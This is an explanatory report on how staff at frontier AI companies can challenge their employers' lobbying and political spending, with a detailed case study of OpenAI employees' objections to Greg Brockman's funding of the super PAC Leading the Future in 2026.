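# Employee dissent at frontier AI labs as a check on corporate lobbying

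## What political work do AI companies do, and what can staff object to?

Frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, try to shape the laws that will govern those models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all employ lobbyists in Washington, and some of their executives and investors fund election campaigns. Lobbying, in the broad sense, is any attempt by a company or its leaders to influence law or policy, whether through private meetings with officials, public campaigns or election spending. Most of it is legal in the United States, so employees who dislike what their company lobbies for can seldom point to a broken law. Their leverage is their value to the company and whatever they know about its methods.

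### The forms the work takes

Registered lobbying is the most closely documented form of political work. According to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the law defines a lobbyist as someone who contacts officials more than once for a paying client and spends at least 20 percent of their time working for that client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who sees a few senators each year does not meet this definition. Under guidance from the Clerk of the House, an organisation with in-house lobbyists does not have to register if it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. The large AI companies passed that threshold long ago. Anthropic reported spending $2.11 million on lobbying for July to September 2026, and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).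 Anthropic's filing listed child online safety, chip export controls and who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's contacts with officials covered cybersecurity tests for its models and antitrust protection for competitors that share information.

Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) found that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The older technology companies still have far larger lobbying teams. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists at six AI and technology companies early in the year, of whom Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta employed 174.

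Companies also write to legislators and testify before them, often on state bills that federal filings do not cover. OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, urging him to sign SB 1119, a bill on young people's safety when they use AI. But its lobbyists had worked against an earlier California bill on children and chatbots, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Technology industry groups also opposed that bill, and a company that belongs to such a group can oppose a bill through it without signing a letter itself. These trade associations may lobby without limit and may campaign in elections as long as campaigning is not their primary activity, according to Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025).

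A company may not give its own funds to a federal candidate, but it may pay to set up and run a political action committee, or corporate PAC, which gives away money that individuals have contributed. FEC's *Corporate PAC Operations, Part 1* (2025), training material from the Federal Election Commission, states that the committee may ask shareholders, salaried managers and professionals, and their families for contributions. Engineers count as professionals, so most of an AI company's technical staff probably qualify. The committee may ask other employees only twice a year, by post at home, through an arrangement that hides from the company who gave. Every request must say that the employee can refuse without reprisal. FEC's *Corporate PAC Operations, Part 2* (2025) gives the limit on contributions to a candidate as $5,000 per election, or $3,500 if the committee has not yet qualified as a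 "multicandidate" committee. These sums are small, but this is the only form of political spending that staff can reduce simply by declining to contribute.

A super PAC, by contrast, can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate with them. Companies can donate to one directly unless they have a federal contract. According to the FEC's *Federal government contractors* (2024), the ban on contractors begins when the government requests proposals or negotiations open, whichever comes first, and lasts until the work or the negotiations end. The contractor's officers and employees can still give from their personal assets, and Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* adds that the contractor can still run a corporate PAC. So when an AI company sells to federal agencies, large donations to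 super PACs have to come from individuals.

A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a non-profit that may campaign on policy without limit. The IRS also lets it support or oppose candidates, as long as that is not its primary activity. It does not have to publish its donors.

The last category is political donations that executives call personal. Most are modest, but a few are very large. Gizmodo reported that the largest campaign contributions by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2025 were $7,000 and $6,600. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes restrictive AI regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

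| Form | What the public can see | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Registered federal lobbying | Quarterly spending, subjects and offices contacted, but not always the side taken | Usually the policy or global affairs team |
| Letters and testimony | The text, once someone publishes it | The policy team, with top executives on major bills |
| Trade association | The association's own filings, which rarely show which member wanted what | The association, with the company as one voice |
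| Corporate PAC | Donors above $200 a year, and gifts to candidates | The committee's officers, usually company managers |
| Super PAC | Donors and spending, though a donor may be a non-profit with hidden backers | The donor chooses to give; the super PAC chooses how to spend |
| 501(c)(4) | Donors only if they or the group choose to reveal them | Company leaders set the gift and its terms; the group spends it |
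| Executive's personal gift | Whatever the recipient has to disclose | The executive alone |

Federal lobbying has the fullest public record but involves some of the smallest sums. The Brockmans' single gift to Leading the Future was about sixteen times what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying in a quarter. The gift is also harder for employees to object to, because it was not a company decision that a manager could reverse.

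### Anthropic's donation and OpenAI's memo

On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a new 501(c)(4) led by Republican and Democratic strategists. The group wants more openness from AI companies about the risks of their models, tighter export controls on chips, and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also opposes federal pre-emption of state AI laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards in their place. Anthropic said it was donating because it did not want to stay out while others wrote the policy, and because vast resources had gone to groups on the opposite side.

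That same Thursday OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told staff in a memo that OpenAI would make no similar donation soon, though employees remained free to back whomever they liked (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, CNN). Lehane told CNN that the company was not funding PACs or 501(c)(4)s because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. By then the Brockmans had given to Leading the Future and had also given $25 million to a super PAC supporting President Trump. In June OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated that the company had given nothing to super PACs or candidates and had no employee-funded PAC, and that the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future was theirs alone.

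The apparent contrast between one company spending on politics and the other abstaining weakened in April, when *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, revealed that Anthropic had barred its gift from use in federal elections. Many news outlets, including Transformer, had assumed that the money would pay for campaign advertisements, and for two months neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected them. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. In July Anthropic gave another $20 million and this time stated openly that neither gift could be used in federal, state or local races (Anthropic, 2026).

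So neither company's own money was available for electing candidates, and on both sides that money came from individuals. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC tied to Public First Action. Much of the $3.4 million that the super PAC raised that quarter came from Anthropic executives and employees. The main difference between the companies was that Anthropic had put its name and $40 million behind a policy campaign, while OpenAI disowned the campaign its president was helping to fund.

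The restriction on Anthropic's gift also leaves more room for political advertising than it might appear to. Transformer describes a Public First Action advertisement that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked voters to call him about AI safeguards. Such an advertisement does not tell anyone how to vote, so it does not necessarily count as campaigning under the tax rules, but it could still help the politician it praises.

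### What staff can object to

An employee may think the company is wrong about a law. Someone at OpenAI may have wanted the California bill that the company's lobbyists opposed. Someone at Anthropic may prefer one federal standard to fifty state ones, or may agree with David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who accused the company of using fear to win rules that suit it. These are ordinary political disagreements about lawful positions. Management can hear the objection and keep its position, and the employee has no neutral authority to appeal to.

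Other objections concern the method. An employee could support a proposal in full and still object to hiding who paid to promote it. In early 2026 the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which OpenAI was funding, asked child-safety organisations to support a California proposal for age checks and other protections in AI products. Gizmodo, citing the San Francisco Standard, wrote that the funding blindsided a number of the people involved. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $10 million for the company's pledge to the campaign.

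Staff can win an objection to how their company lobbies more easily than an objection to its policy positions, because it can unite colleagues who disagree about regulation and can rest on the company's own stated standards. OpenAI's June statement, for example, condemned "astroturfing", or passing off a paid campaign as a popular movement. Publicity also does damage by itself, since a hidden funder loses the benefit of secrecy once anyone names it.

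Staff can also object to political conduct that breaks the law. A federal contractor might give corporate money to a super PAC, a manager might threaten the job of an employee who refuses to contribute to the corporate PAC, or a company might lobby above the registration threshold without registering. Such reports come closest to what whistleblower statutes protect, since most of the statutes cover illegality or danger rather than bad policy.

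Employees can find it hard to tell which kind of problem they are looking at. If Anthropic's first gift, as it stood in March 2026, could have been spent on elections, the contractor ban would have raised a legal question. Because the money was restricted, the gift was a lawful policy choice, and the remaining complaint was about candour, since the company had let a false impression stand. An employee who had read only the public announcement could not have known whether the problem was legal or one of candour.

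### What staff can do about it

Employment in the United States is at-will by default, which means either the company or the worker may end it at any time and for any reason the law does not forbid. An engineer fired for criticising the company's stance on a bill therefore has a legal claim only if a statute, contract or court-made exception protects that criticism.

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, provides the usual framework for thinking about people in this position. It describes what customers, employees or citizens do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave ("exit"), or they can complain and try to change it from within ("voice"). Loyalty to the organisation delays exit, and may lead people either to speak up or to stay silent and hope the decline will pass.

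The possibility of exit can strengthen or weaken voice. Managers take complaints more seriously when they believe the person complaining might leave, so a researcher whom rivals are eager to hire has more influence than one with nowhere else to work. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first, and the company loses its best critics. It might even welcome this, because although it loses skilled people, it also faces less internal opposition to its lobbying. Loyalty can help by keeping critics at the company long enough to argue, provided they would still leave in the end.

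Hirschman also noticed that people cannot escape some problems by leaving. A customer can escape a bad product by switching brands, but a parent who takes a child out of a failing public school still lives in a society that the school helps to shape. Similarly, a researcher who resigns over an AI company's campaign against a safety law will still live under whatever law results, and will have given up a place from which to argue about it. This gives the researcher a reason to stay and fight that the customer does not have.

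Dissent works as a check only if it changes something outside the meeting where staff express it. The company might drop or reverse a position on a bill, the company or an executive might withhold money, or staff might expose a hidden tactic so that legislators and voters can discount it. An internal debate, a sympathetic reply from management or a carefully worded statement is not enough, although any of them may precede such a change. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that staff pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May 2026, shortly before the company published its June statement. The statement clarified OpenAI's position but did not move any money.

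It is harder to show that staff dissent caused a change in a company's political activity than to show that the change happened. OpenAI gave up its own California ballot measure on children and AI in favour of a joint one with Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, but the visible pressure came from that group's rival measure. As far as the public record shows, outsiders and reporters exposed the funding of the children's coalition. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported for The Next Web that Brockman had told staff, who had been complaining, that he had no plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. He might still have made that decision without their complaints, because an election was weeks away, the gift was drawing bad publicity, and he called the matter a distraction.

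## Which channels can carry an objection to the company's lobbying?

Only the head of policy, the chief executive and, if it chooses to step in, the board can change an AI company's position on a bill. An employee who objects has to reach one of them and get a reply, but hardly anyone at the company has a duty to reply. The staff who have that duty handle misconduct, and a lobbying position rarely counts as misconduct.

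### Chats, meetings and the policy team

Most objections begin as talk among colleagues. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 over safety, staff at several AI companies discussed it in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had said publicly what they had all been saying. Management had not needed to respond to that opinion while it stayed in the chat. A chat can show people how many colleagues agree with them, and a thread on a company-wide channel, like the OpenAI Slack thread about Leading the Future, shows management too.

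An executive questioned at a staff meeting has to answer in front of the employees who asked, and they can repeat the answer. In the week Coxon resigned, Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow development alongside rival labs, and the press had the remark within days. That remark was about safety, but the May 2026 meeting at which staff pressed Lehane about the super PAC worked the same way, and they got an answer. However, the executive only has to answer, and can do so carefully without changing the policy.

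An employee can also write to the policy team, which drafts the letters and briefs the lobbyists. A researcher who knows the technology better than the policy staff probably has the best chance of persuading them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that some at OpenAI believe they helped move the company away from resisting regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the change to what the company was seeing in its own technology.

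Timing is the main weakness of this route. Companies file their lobbying reports after the quarter has ended, and they seldom tell the whole staff about a position before taking it to legislators. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, complained that Anthropic had been quietly circulating a draft federal bill that would have barred states from requiring safety plans or incident reports. Its terms became public when the text leaked, and an engineer who had never heard of the draft could not have asked about it.

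### Reporting policies and hotlines

Unlike a meeting, a reporting policy provides a fixed recipient, a procedure and a ban on retaliation. The fullest published one is OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which covers misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or a company policy, or endangering health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's products, models or services could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include bribery and media leaks but not lobbying or political spending.

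An objection to lobbying might still qualify. OpenAI welcomes reports of unlisted misconduct, so an employee who found that the company had secretly paid a super PAC could report a breach of the law or, if the June statement on political advocacy counts as policy, a breach of company policy. It would be harder to report a concern that defeating a safety bill will make AI more dangerous, because the definition of a safety concern refers to risks from the company's technology, and a campaign against a bill is only indirectly related to those risks.

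OpenAI's procedure makes it even harder to object to lobbying. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, assigns an investigator (typically from Compliance, employee relations or security) and promises an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the Compliance team asks subject experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, but there is no formal investigation. The team can then refer the matter to senior leadership, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also conclude that the concern "raises a business or policy decision" that the proper people have made or are making, a description that fits a lobbying position almost exactly.

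OpenAI staff can report concerns anonymously through its Integrity Line, by voice or in writing, and Compliance can reply without learning who they are. The company also tells staff that they may go to outside authorities, including Congress, without warning it first. This is useful for objections to lobbying because Congress is often the body that OpenAI is lobbying. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against people who reasonably believe that misconduct has occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. An engineer who told a Senate office that lobbyists had played down a model's dangerous abilities could fairly claim that protection, but one who said that OpenAI was wrong about the bill probably could not.

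*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, a non-profit that advises AI insiders, found the policy much better than the three-page 2024 version. But it found no way to appeal, no direct route to the safety committee for someone unhappy with the outcome, and no clear sign that Compliance is independent of the legal department and executives. AIWI also warned that a company's promise not to retaliate may not bind it in court, because most US employment contracts let the employer dismiss staff at will.

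Anthropic's published policy is narrower and covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on safeguards for more capable models. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of those rules, and staff can file them anonymously through an outside firm's software. AIWI pointed out in December 2025 that the policy leaves out most violations of law, which Anthropic handles under policies it had not published. Anthropic also lists two other internal channels, an emergency alert for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. So every Anthropic channel that outsiders can examine concerns safety.

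Google's and Meta's reporting channels cover breaches of the law and of company rules. Google tells employees to take a suspected breach of its code of conduct to a manager, human resources, its ethics team or the Alphabet Helpline. They can also send a letter, anonymously if they wish, to the Audit Committee of Alphabet's board about misconduct by the chief executive or another top manager. Alphabet tells anonymous helpline users to check back because investigators cannot contact them.

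Meta (2026) runs a similar system called SpeakUp, which permits anonymity "in many cases". Its code of conduct has a section on dealing with governments and political entities, so staff could presumably use SpeakUp to report a lobbyist who broke those rules. But Meta requires the same approvals for political spending as for any other expense, and a donation approved by the right managers breaks no rule.

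So staff can report corrupt lobbying but not lobbying they think is wrong. An intermediate case is reporting that the company deceived regulators, outside testers or the public about risk. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded companies on whether their policies protect staff who do this, as one of 29 features of those policies. Anthropic, Google and Meta scored 10 out of 10 and OpenAI scored 2. Google's and Meta's scores rest partly on what they told the institute, since neither publishes its full whistleblowing policy. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel, but only for reports of catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act.

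Anthropic averaged 5.7 across all 29 features, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. These averages are rough. For example, the institute gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about top executives, but AIWI found no such process in the policy. OpenAI had told the institute in a survey that staff can report to a board member or committee, but the policy does not list either as a recipient of misconduct reports. All four companies scored zero for tracking what happens to reports, and without figures on outcomes, outsiders cannot judge how often a report changes anything.

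### Boards and trusts

A board can overrule executives on any subject, including lobbying. OpenAI's top body is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and security practices across the company. The committee could reasonably ask why OpenAI opposes a law requiring practices that OpenAI already follows, but its stated remit does not include positions on legislation. Under the published policy, staff concerns also reach the committee only if Compliance escalates them.

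Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust of five people with no financial stake in the company. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Trust can choose and remove a growing share of Anthropic's directors, rising to a majority, and must receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the business. The Trust and the company share the same purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An employee could write to the trustees and argue that a particular lobbying campaign betrays that purpose. The trustees could raise the objection with the directors they appointed, or replace those directors in time. The institute does not list a veto over lobbying positions among the Trust's powers. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the arrangement, which gives the trustees a reason to save their influence for more serious disputes.

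Google and Meta have ordinary for-profit boards, and their founders hold enough votes to choose the directors. An employee who writes to a director there is asking someone whose seat depends on the founders to overrule managers the founders support. At all four companies, the director or trustee can leave the letter unanswered.

### Staff as shareholders

AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which at a listed company can let them put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting, a right they don't have as employees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sets the terms in Rule 14a-8. For the 2026 meetings, a shareholder needed to have held voting shares worth at least $25,000 for a year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. The proposal could be up to 500 words long, and the company had to print it in the papers sent to all shareholders unless the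 rule gave grounds for leaving it out. The board's reasons for opposing the proposal usually appeared beside it.

Shareholders who file proposals on lobbying usually ask for a yearly report on the company's lobbying policies, its payments for direct and grassroots lobbying, its dues to trade associations that lobby, and the board's oversight of lobbying. Google's or Meta's staff would have learned from such a report which groups were opposing a bill with their employer's money. Such a report covers only company money, so even if OpenAI were listed, the report would not have included the Brockmans' personal gift. The shareholder vote on the proposal is also advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority.

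A company may exclude a shareholder proposal about its "ordinary business". SEC staff have tended to apply this exclusion to proposals about lobbying on a particular bill, but not to general requests for lobbying disclosure. A Google engineer who owns Alphabet stock could therefore ask the company to report on its lobbying, but probably could not ask it to stop opposing a named AI law.

Companies gained more freedom to exclude shareholder proposals in 2025. In February the SEC's staff told them that a proposal on a social issue escapes the ordinary-business exclusion only if the issue matters to the particular company, not just to society. Companies had normally asked the staff to confirm that they would not object to an exclusion, but in November the staff stopped giving their view on most exclusions for the season ending in September 2026. Companies still had to notify the SEC but could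 judge their own grounds, and a shareholder who disagreed had to sue. The SEC also put a broader rewrite of its shareholder-proposal rule on its agenda.

Shareholders at both Alphabet and Meta have voted several times on lobbying disclosure proposals, which have always lost. The founders' special shares make defeat close to certain. Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each and give him about 61 percent of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control slightly more than half at Alphabet. A proposal that wins 20 percent at Alphabet has therefore won about 40 percent of the votes the founders do not hold. Microsoft has no such founder shares, but a 2021 proposal there for a report on whether its lobbying matched its stated policies also failed, with more than a third of the vote.

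Founder control can also keep shareholders from reintroducing a proposal. A company may exclude a proposal if shareholders have voted on the same subject three times in five years and support in the latest vote was below 25 percent. At Meta, a proposal that Zuckerberg opposed would need almost two-thirds of everyone else's votes to reach that figure. Google's employees face another obstacle. Alphabet pays them in Class C shares, which carry no votes, so an engineer would have to buy voting shares to qualify to file a proposal.

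In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to list their shares, The Irish Times reported. Someone who buys $25,000 of a company's voting stock on its first day of trading and keeps it can file a shareholder proposal a year later. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must weigh its public purpose against profit, and holders of $2 million of listed stock can sue if they fail to. Some long-serving employees may well own that much, but a lawsuit over a lobbying position would be unlikely to succeed, since the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could have made.

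### Going outside

The remaining channels are public. Staff can sign open letters or post on X, where Curi found that the labs give researchers a good deal of freedom. They can donate to the other side, as Anthropic employees did to the super PAC Public First. They can form a union, which in the United States can make an employer bargain over pay and conditions once recognized, but not over lobbying. They can resign publicly, as Coxon did, or leak. Leaking is the riskiest of these. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety group, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Taking a greater risk does not reliably bring a better answer, and for people who want to keep their jobs, the staff meeting offers the best trade-off between risk and results.

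| Channel | Cost to the employee | Power to compel an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or message board | Low, though managers may read it | None |
| Staff meeting | Low to moderate, since everyone sees who asked | An executive has to say something on the spot |
| Question to the policy team | Low | None |
| Hotline or reporting policy | Low if anonymous | Good for misconduct; poor for a lawful lobbying position |
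| Letter to a director or trustee | Moderate, because it goes over managers' heads | None, though the reader can overrule executives or press the board |
| Shareholder proposal | Voting shares held for one to three years, and a public name | The company must print it or find grounds to exclude it; the vote is advisory |
| Open letter | Moderate, higher for the first to sign | Publicity only |
| Donation to the other side | The money, and often a public record | None |
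| Union | High, and it needs many colleagues | A duty to bargain, but over pay and conditions |
| Resignation | The job and any shares not yet earned | Publicity only |
| Leak | The job, and possibly a lawsuit | No formal power, but reporters will ask the company to comment |

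## Did staff pressure end the OpenAI president's funding of a super PAC?

In 2026 OpenAI employees used a staff meeting, a Slack thread and their own donations to oppose Leading the Future (LTF), a super PAC that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund. On June 11 Brockman told them that he had no plans to give it more, although he and his wife Anna had pledged another $25 million. This is the best-documented case of AI staff objecting to a leader's political spending before the leader changed his plans. It is less clear whether the objections caused the change, or whether going without the money affected LTF.

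### A super PAC on the crypto model

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, launched LTF in August 2025 with Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. They announced more than $100 million in funding. The Brockmans pledged about half of that, and LTF said their money would arrive as $25 million in 2025 and $25 million in 2026.

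The founders copied Fairshake, a network of super PACs that cryptocurrency companies funded in the 2024 elections. According to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*, Fairshake spent about $135 million that year, often on advertisements that attacked a candidate without mentioning crypto, and won almost every race it entered. Politicians who had watched a colleague lose had a reason to leave the industry alone, since Fairshake could spend against them too. Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's former spokesman, now runs LTF with another political operative, Zac Moffat.

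LTF is a network of groups. Think Big spends in Democratic races, American Mission spends in Republican races, and Build American AI, a 501(c)(4), campaigns on policy. LTF says it supports national AI rules and opposes those that "unduly constrain or delay AI development".

The network's most prominent target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety and reporting requirements for the largest AI developers. Bores was running in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. Gold reported that LTF had paid for advertisements against him by mid-February 2026.

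### From the first complaints to the June statement

Staff were complaining about LTF by February, the month of Lehane's memo. That month, Brockman told Wired that his political donations served the company's mission. Many staff did not accept the distinction between the president's money and the company's. Stan, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that employees criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block AI regulation.

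LTF's methods then became a separate embarrassment. In the spring, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. LTF replied that a vendor had used the service without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract. A week after Johnston's discovery, Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that marketing agencies working for Build American AI were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a danger to Americans. The newsletter Obsolete, which collected these episodes, also described two anonymous X accounts that Lorenz and Johnston traced to Build American AI. One mocked people who fear AI, and the other posed as one of them and posted a picture of an assault rifle.

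An employee told Transformer that staff asked OpenAI to clarify its relationship with LTF at the May meeting with Lehane. They had also complained about some of the company's own policy positions. OpenAI published its answer on June 1. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026, in Semafor) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview that day. In the statement, OpenAI said that "no outside political group" spoke for the company and that it did not direct LTF's activities or "have visibility into their operations".

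Some of the critics welcomed the statement, including Jason Wolfe, who researches how to make AI systems behave as intended. He said he disliked much of what he had heard about LTF. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, pointed out that staff could now show the statement to congressional aides. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, said that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what LTF wants. If he was right, the statement could reduce the super PAC's influence by keeping legislators from mistaking its views for OpenAI's.

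But the argument continued on Slack for ten days. One participant warned that researchers could leave for Anthropic, and 24 colleagues marked the message "agree". Kwon replied in the thread. Those 24 were a small fraction of a company that employs thousands, but Slack shows who left each reaction, so executives could see their names. The warning also carried a credible threat to leave, which Hirschman thought made managers take complaints seriously.

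### What the June statement left out

OpenAI's statement described the relationship in the present tense and did not explain how LTF had begun. Lehane had taken part in the first conversations about it, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that LTF's founders consulted him while they were setting it up. He knew the model well from leading much of the political work at the crypto company Coinbase when it was a major Fairshake donor. People in AI policy circles also believe he picked Vlasto to help run LTF, which neither OpenAI nor LTF denied when Transformer asked.

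The evidence that OpenAI's money was involved is weaker. Nathan Leamer, executive director of Build American AI, wrote in a text message on May 3 that four entities were funding his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". When the newsletter later asked how the operation divided its work, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffat and Vlasto. LTF's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that no group in the network had ever received OpenAI money and that Moffat and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI denied that it or the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI and said that Lehane had no current involvement with the super PAC.

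Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman, in which case neither he nor the company was lying. He also wrote that LTF funds his group, so some of the Brockmans' money could have reached it indirectly. Outsiders can't check, because the group does not publish its donors. Lehane's part in the founding is better established, since OpenAI concedes it. Staff who had asked for a clear account of the relationship would most have wanted to see that fact in the statement.

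By June LTF's positions had also moved closer to OpenAI's. Build American AI endorsed an Illinois safety bill soon after OpenAI did, and LTF endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against the act's co-author. OpenAI might still have influenced the network, or LTF might equally have been trying to keep a donor who had begun to doubt it.

Theodore Schleifer, who covers political money for the New York Times, observed that when an executive gives in a "personal capacity", the company can either disown the gift or take credit for it, whichever is convenient. OpenAI's staff were trying to stop the company from taking credit for its president's gifts.

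### Brockman's message

On June 11 Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt terrible that LTF "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become such a distraction for people there. He added that he and Anna had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

He did not announce this publicly. Schleifer and Mike Isaac obtained the message and reported it in the New York Times on September 30. Representatives of the Brockmans and LTF declined to comment. Outsiders had meanwhile continued to assume that the money would come. In mid-July, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) still described the Brockmans' payments as half of a $50 million commitment.

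The delay probably helped LTF. If a super PAC influences politicians partly through fear, its influence depends on how much they expect it to spend as well as how much it has. If Brockman had told the public what he told his staff, candidates would have known nearly four months earlier that one of LTF's largest donors had stopped giving.

### Staff money on the other side

Some OpenAI employees also paid to oppose LTF. In June a group of technology workers and unions launched Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who want stricter safety rules for AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, put its initial size at $5 million. By mid-July seven current OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that. Wolfe and two other researchers, Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele, gave $5,000 each.

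Cerón Uribe gave another $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores, and $28,000 directly to three candidates. He told Wired that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

Other staff gave smaller amounts to candidates. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, counted 16 OpenAI employees who gave Bores a total of $86,000, and 17 who gave $93,000 to Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the AI safety bill SB 1047 and was running for Congress. Including gifts to Manny Rutinel, a Colorado legislator behind that state's AI law, staff gave about $220,000 directly to the three campaigns. Staff donations to candidates and both super PACs total about $635,000, two-thirds of it from Cerón Uribe. The Brockmans had given LTF about 40 times that total.

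Anthropic employees gave far more than OpenAI employees, but they were on the same side as their chief executive. Five of them put $2.2 million into Public First, which Amodei also funded, and 45 gave Bores a total of $254,000. These gifts increased the company's political influence, whereas OpenAI employees gave in protest against their president's politics.

The dates do not fit well with the idea that donations from OpenAI staff helped change Brockman's mind. Guardrails Alliance launched around the time of his message, and the press reported the staff's donations to it a month later. Staff made some of their direct donations to candidates earlier. A version of Transformer's election tracker based on earlier filings lists $50,000 from OpenAI staff to Bores and $53,050 to Wiener. Anyone at OpenAI could have looked these up, but there is no evidence that Brockman did or that they influenced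 him.

### Why did Brockman stop?

The main evidence that staff pressure mattered is Brockman's message. He sent it to employees at the end of a ten-day argument among them, and the reason he gave was the effect on them. An unnamed source also said that staff pushback was part of the decision. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it has an interest in claiming a success against its rival.

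But the second $25 million was already late before staff confronted Lehane in May and before the Slack thread began. LTF had told the New York Times in February that the money would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, and by the end of March it had not. If Brockman had already decided by then not to pay, only the earlier complaints could have influenced him. He might also have been slow to pay and not decided until June.

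Brockman also had his own objections to LTF. In a May interview he said he did not agree with all of its spending decisions, and the source who mentioned the staff's part in his decision said Brockman disliked the campaign against Bores. He may have come to that view on his own, or partly because colleagues he respected kept telling him the campaign was wrong.

Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, offered a different explanation. He responded to the news by saying "the pressure is working", according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. He meant progressives' effort to make LTF's money so unpopular that Democrats would refuse it. Brockman may well have noticed that campaign, but the published parts of his message are about OpenAI and its staff, and Casar cited no other evidence. Casar was also reacting in the autumn to a decision that Brockman had announced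 internally in June. The June date also makes the approaching midterms a weaker explanation than they seemed when the news broke five weeks before election day.

OpenAI's commercial interests may have mattered more. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, a non-profit that presses companies to disclose political spending, warned that executives' contributions "can pose a serious risk" to a company. Altman was also distancing himself from election spending, saying on June 3 that he had no plans to donate in that year's elections, though he sympathised with those who did. He told reporters that OpenAI's competitors were using money against it and "we have to be able to fight back", Birnbaum reported for Bloomberg in *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections, backs funding reform*. So the staff had not persuaded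 their chief executive that such spending was wrong.

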